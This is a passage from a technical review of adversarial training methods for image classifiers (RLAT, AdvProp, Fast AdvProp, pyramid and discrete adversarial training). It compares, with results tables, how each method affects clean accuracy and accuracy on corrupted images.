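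| Adversarial, perceptual distance | 86.5% | 48.8% |
| Gaussian noise on half of each batch | 83.8% | 55.2% |
| AugMix | 86.7% | 52.3% |
| AugMix and perceptual distance | 86.8% | 54.8% |

On the larger photographs, the small budget clearly does no harm, but the L∞ gain of 0.2 points could easily be chance, and the L2 gain is only 0.9 points. The same two methods gained about eight and nine points on CIFAR-10.

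The best budgets here are extremely small. Kireev and colleagues widened each search until the best value was no longer at the edge of the range, so the best L2 budget on ImageNet-100 was 0.05 or 0.1. A budget of 0.1 spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image changes each value by less than a tenth of one brightness level. Changing every value by 4/255 gives an L2 norm about 60 times as large.

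The search over budgets used ImageNet-100 because running it on full ImageNet would have taken too much compute. The images are the same size, but the task is easier because there are a tenth as many classes and so fewer similar categories to confuse. A ResNet-18 reaches 86.6% clean accuracy on ImageNet-100, compared with 69.8% on all 1,000 classes. The best budget may depend on the number of classes, the amount of training data and the size of the network, so the budgets and gains found on ImageNet-100 may not carry over.

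### The perceptual variant

An L2 budget is a poor measure of how different two images look. Moving an image sideways by one pixel produces a large L2 distance but is hardly visible. Kireev and colleagues therefore tried LPIPS, a distance that compares the features that two images produce inside a trained network:

$$d_{\text{LPIPS}}(x,x')^2=\sum_{l}\alpha_l\,\|\phi_l(x)-\phi_l(x')\|_2^2$$

Here $\phi_l(x)$ stands for the features of image $x$ at layer $l$, and $\alpha_l$ is the weight of that layer. Finding the worst image within a given LPIPS distance is slow, because the attack must repeatedly bring the image back inside the limit. Their method, relaxed LPIPS adversarial training (RLAT), avoids this by changing the features directly:

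1. Compute how the loss would change with the pixel values and with the features at several layers of the network.
2. At each of these layers, add a change of fixed L2 length in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss with all of these changes in place.

As a shortcut, the method doesn't require that a real image could produce the changed features. Training on ImageNet-100 takes 6.2 hours, compared with 5.8 for L2 or L∞ adversarial training and 3.9 for standard training.

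RLAT adds 1.3 points to the standard network's corruption accuracy. It adds 2.5 points when combined with AugMix, an augmentation method that blends several altered copies of an image, and 0.6 when combined with Rusak and colleagues' noise training. The benefits of a weak adversary and of augmentation therefore overlap only partly. AugMix alone adds 4.8 points to standard training, far more than any of the adversarial methods alone.

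Kireev and colleagues also tested Fast PAT, an earlier perceptual method. Its network has a clean accuracy of only 71.5% and an average corruption accuracy of 45.2%. That average is below the standard network's, but Fast PAT does better at the highest severity. The comparison is uneven because Fast PAT used a ResNet-50 and the standard network is a ResNet-18.

### The budget on full ImageNet

Salman and colleagues' public ResNets cover a range of budgets, so the search is possible on full ImageNet without training new networks. In scores from Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), the ResNet-50 with a weak L2 budget of 0.25 was within 0.1 points of the one at zero. There could still be a small gain at 0.05 or 0.1, the values that did best on ImageNet-100.

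The loss is clear at larger budgets. In Taori and colleagues' 2020 table, ResNet-50s trained at L∞ budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 score about 9 and 18 points below the standard one. Together, these two sets of scores resemble the part of the CIFAR-10 curve where accuracy falls as the budget grows, without the eight-point rise that comes before it.

ARES-Bench (2023) includes two robust ResNet-152s trained with different perturbation budgets. Liu and colleagues trained one at 4/255. The other is an older network with denoising layers, and they put its budget at 16/255 in their analysis, although they also give it as 8/255.

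| ResNet-152 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | 1 − mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.2% | Not listed | 30.7 |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 72.4% | 46.7% | 24.4 |
| Adversarial with denoising, 16/255 | 65.4% | 41.0% | 17.5 |

The network with the larger budget does worse on every measure in the table. It does better only against stronger attacks, such as those at 8/255. A budget far above what a user needs therefore lowers accuracy on clean images, on corrupted images and under weak attacks.

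The budget may not explain the whole 6.9-point difference on corrupted images, since only the newer network was trained with heavy augmentation. The denoising layers are unlikely to be a cause, because in Taori and colleagues' table, a ResNet-152 with these layers is 2.2 points more accurate on corrupted images than the same group's ResNet-152 without them.

### AdvProp

Developers who want better ordinary accuracy and don't need resistance to attacks can use adversarial images as extra training data. Xie, Tan and colleagues did this with a method called AdvProp in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019).

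They suspected that adversarial training harms clean accuracy because clean and adversarial images produce features with different statistics. Many convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract the average of each feature over a batch and divide by its standard deviation. If a batch mixes the two kinds of image, the average suits neither. AdvProp keeps two sets of these layers:

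1. Take a batch of clean images and attack them, using the auxiliary normalisation layers.
2. Pass the clean images through the network with the main normalisation layers, and the attacked copies through it with the auxiliary ones.
3. Add the two losses and update the weights. Both kinds of image share every layer except normalisation.
4. After training, discard the auxiliary layers and use only the main ones.

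Xie and colleagues tested eight sizes of EfficientNet, a family of convolutional networks, from the small B0 to the large B7. AdvProp lowered the mCE of all eight by 2.1 to 7.0 points. They also tried mixing the images without separate normalisation for the two largest. The table shows mCE, so lower is better.

| Network | Clean images only | Mixed, shared normalisation | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
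| EfficientNet-B6 | 60.6 | 55.8 | 53.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 59.4 | 56.0 | 52.9 |

Mixing the images without separate normalisation gave more than half of the improvement in both networks. Separate normalisation matters more for clean accuracy in weaker networks. On four ResNets, plain mixing lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.4 to 0.8.

Kireev and colleagues found even less need for separate normalisation at a small budget. On CIFAR-10, AdvProp reached 82.9% corruption accuracy and ordinary L∞ adversarial training 82.7%, though AdvProp had higher clean accuracy, 94.7% against 93.3%. Clean and adversarial images presumably differ less when the attack is weak, so one set of normalisation statistics fits both.

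The best attack strength also depends on the network. EfficientNet-B0 has its highest clean accuracy with a budget of 1/255, and B7 does better with 4/255 or 6/255. Xie and colleagues suggest that small networks lack the capacity to learn from strong attacks. If corruption accuracy follows the same pattern, the tiny budgets that suit a ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100 may be too small for a large network.

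### The cost of AdvProp and a cheaper version

In *Fast AdvProp*, Mei, Han and colleagues (2022) repeated the AdvProp experiment on a ResNet-50. With $K$ attack steps, AdvProp needs $K+2$ passes for each image: $K$ to make the attack, one for the clean copy and one for the attacked copy. Training with five steps therefore takes seven times as much computation as ordinary training.

| ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Error on ImageNet-C | Training cost |
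|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 76.2% | 58.5 | 1× |
| AdvProp, five-step attack | 77.0% | 52.0 | 7× |
| AdvProp, one-step attack | 77.5% | 54.3 | 3× |
| Fast AdvProp | 76.5% | 56.4 | 1× |

Mei and colleagues report an error of 58.5% for a standard ResNet-50 and label it mCE, but it is probably a plain average over the corruptions. It is close to the roughly 60% plain error that other groups measure, whereas Xie and colleagues report an mCE of 74.8 for a standard ResNet-50. If it is a plain average, AdvProp raises corruption accuracy from 41.5% to 48.0%. Ordinary adversarial training at 4/255 lowers it by about nine points on the same architecture, so adversarial images can help or harm a ResNet-50 depending on how the training uses them.

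A weaker attack does not always improve accuracy on corrupted images. The one-step version has the highest clean accuracy in the table, but its error on ImageNet-C is 2.3 points higher than that of the five-step version.

Fast AdvProp removes AdvProp's extra compute in three ways. It attacks only a portion of each batch (a fifth in one experiment), also uses each attack gradient to update the weights, and shortens training to compensate for the remaining passes. It keeps about a third of AdvProp's improvement on ImageNet-C. Cutting ordinary AdvProp to the same compute, by training for 15 epochs instead of 105, lowers clean accuracy to 66.8% and raises the ImageNet-C error to 66.2.

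### Pyramid Adversarial Training

AdvProp's separate layers do not fit a ViT, which has no batch normalisation. Herrmann, Sargent and colleagues, in *Pyramid Adversarial Training Improves ViT Performance*, developed an alternative with a different attack. Their reasoning is that an attack free to change every pixel by a large amount can destroy the object, whereas a change of brightness can be just as large and leave it recognisable. They therefore allow large changes only if whole squares of pixels change together:

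$$x^{a}=C\Big(\tilde{x}+\sum_{s}m_s\,C_{\varepsilon_s}(\delta_s)\Big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the augmented training image, and $\delta_s$ is a change with one value per colour channel for each square of $s$ by $s$ pixels. $C_{\varepsilon_s}$ limits that change to 6/255, $m_s$ multiplies it, and the outer $C$ keeps the result within the valid pixel range. The default attack uses squares with sides of 32, 16 and 1 pixels and multipliers of 20, 10 and 1. It can therefore change each pixel separately by up to 6/255 and each 32 by 32 square as a whole by up to 120/255.

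One training step runs as follows:

1. Pick a wrong label at random and use PGD to find changes at all three scales that push the network towards it. Attacking the true label directly had let the network learn to recognise the attack itself.
2. Switch off the same randomly chosen parts of the network for the clean image and the attacked copy. Networks often train with some units (dropout) or whole layers (stochastic depth) switched off, and earlier methods did this only for the clean image.
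3. Add the clean loss and a weighted adversarial loss, and update the weights.

The table gives the results for a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone and tested at 224 by 224 pixels.

| ViT-B/16 | Clean accuracy | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with RandAugment | 79.92% | 52.46 |
| Random pyramid changes | 80.06% | 52.49 |
| Pixel attack, matched dropout | 80.42% | 47.68 |
| Pyramid attack, matched dropout | 81.71% | 44.99 |
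| Pyramid attack, dropout on clean images only | 79.43% | 54.70 |

Training with the pyramid attack lowers mCE by 7.5 points compared with a baseline that already uses heavy augmentation. Random changes of the same form give no improvement, so the changes need to be adversarial. Matched dropout is just as necessary, because without it the pyramid model is worse than the baseline on both measures. An ordinary pixel attack with matched dropout gives nearly two thirds of the gain, which suggests that how a network trains on adversarial images can matter more than the form of the attack.

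The paper's two headline figures come from different settings. The 1.82-point gain in clean accuracy comes from models fine-tuned on 384-by-384-pixel images, where the mCE falls from 58.19 to 47.76. The mCE of 41.42, which Herrmann and colleagues (2022) reported as the best without extra data, comes from a ViT-B/16 whose image processing, fine-tuning and dropout they chose for ImageNet-C. Subtracting it from the baseline's 52.46 would therefore overstate the effect of the attack.

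The method also works with more data and on other networks. With ImageNet-21K pre-training, it lowers the mCE of the ViT-B/16 from 46.69 to 40.85. For a ResNet-50 with AdvProp's separate normalisation, the mCE falls from 74.90 to 66.77, but a pixel attack lowers it almost as much, to 66.88. The pyramid's advantage is therefore clearest on transformers and on MLP-Mixer, where the pixel attack lowers the mCE by 0.8 points and the pyramid by 5.6.

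Enlarging a pixel attack doesn't give the same result. Herrmann and colleagues increased the strength of both attacks and found that training with the pixel attack gives worse results beyond a certain size, while training with the pyramid attack works best when the changes are large. The pixel result matches the decline at large budgets in ordinary adversarial training, but the pyramid result shows that the size of the changes isn't the only cause.

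Herrmann and colleagues' frequency analysis offers a possible reason. Pyramid changes are mostly low-frequency, and the pyramid model resists low-frequency noise better than the pixel model does. That might protect it from fog and low contrast, though mCE can't confirm this because it averages over corruption types. They also found that pixel attacks on their ViT concentrate in lower frequencies too, which complicates the frequency account of ordinary adversarial training, which is based on attacks being high-frequency. An attack's frequencies may depend on which network it targets.

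### Discrete adversarial training

*Enhance the Visual Representation via Discrete Adversarial Training* (2022) borrows its form of adversarial training from language models, where an attack replaces words. The procedure has three parts:

1. VQGAN, an image-generating network, represents the photograph as a set of discrete "visual words", each drawn from a fixed vocabulary.
2. An attack alters this representation to make the classifier's task harder.
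3. The classifier trains on the altered examples, with no change to its architecture.

An altered example can still be represented with the vocabulary, so it should look more like a plausible image than a noisy one. This depends on how faithfully VQGAN represents the original image. The paper lists this dependence and the longer training time as limitations.

On a ResNet-50, it raised corruption accuracy by 1.9 points, compared with 6.5 points for AdvProp in the test by Mei and colleagues, although the two groups used different training recipes.

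### Can one model have both kinds of robustness?

The robust ViT-B in ARES-Bench comes closest, with 49.7% robust accuracy at 4/255 and a slightly higher ImageNet-C score than a weak standard counterpart. But it scores 10.9 points lower on the 1 − mCE scale than Herrmann and colleagues' standard ViT-B/16, which was trained on ImageNet with RandAugment and scores 47.5.

The pyramid-trained ViT-B/16 scores 55.0 on that scale, 18.4 points above the robust one and close to the 57.5 scored by the ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21K. But Herrmann and colleagues state that adversarial robustness is not their concern, and Xie and colleagues report no accuracy under attack for AdvProp, so neither result is evidence that one model can be robust to both corruptions and attacks.

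Both probably have low robust accuracy. AdvProp's final network uses normalisation statistics from clean images only. The pyramid attack aims at a random wrong label, which is usually harder to reach than the closest wrong label, so the network trains against a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Tang and colleagues' half-adversarial ViT-B with heavy augmentation also shows that a model can gain on ImageNet-C and still have little resistance to attacks.

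The pyramid-trained ViT-B may still have some resistance to attacks, because the pyramid attack includes pixel-level changes of up to 6/255. Running AutoAttack on it at 4/255 would measure this. For AdvProp, the more interesting test would use the auxiliary normalisation layers, which processed the adversarial images in training and which developers normally discard. EfficientNet-B7 still has a clean accuracy of 83.3% with these layers. Testing that version on both attacks and ImageNet-C would show whether the same weights can be robust to both.
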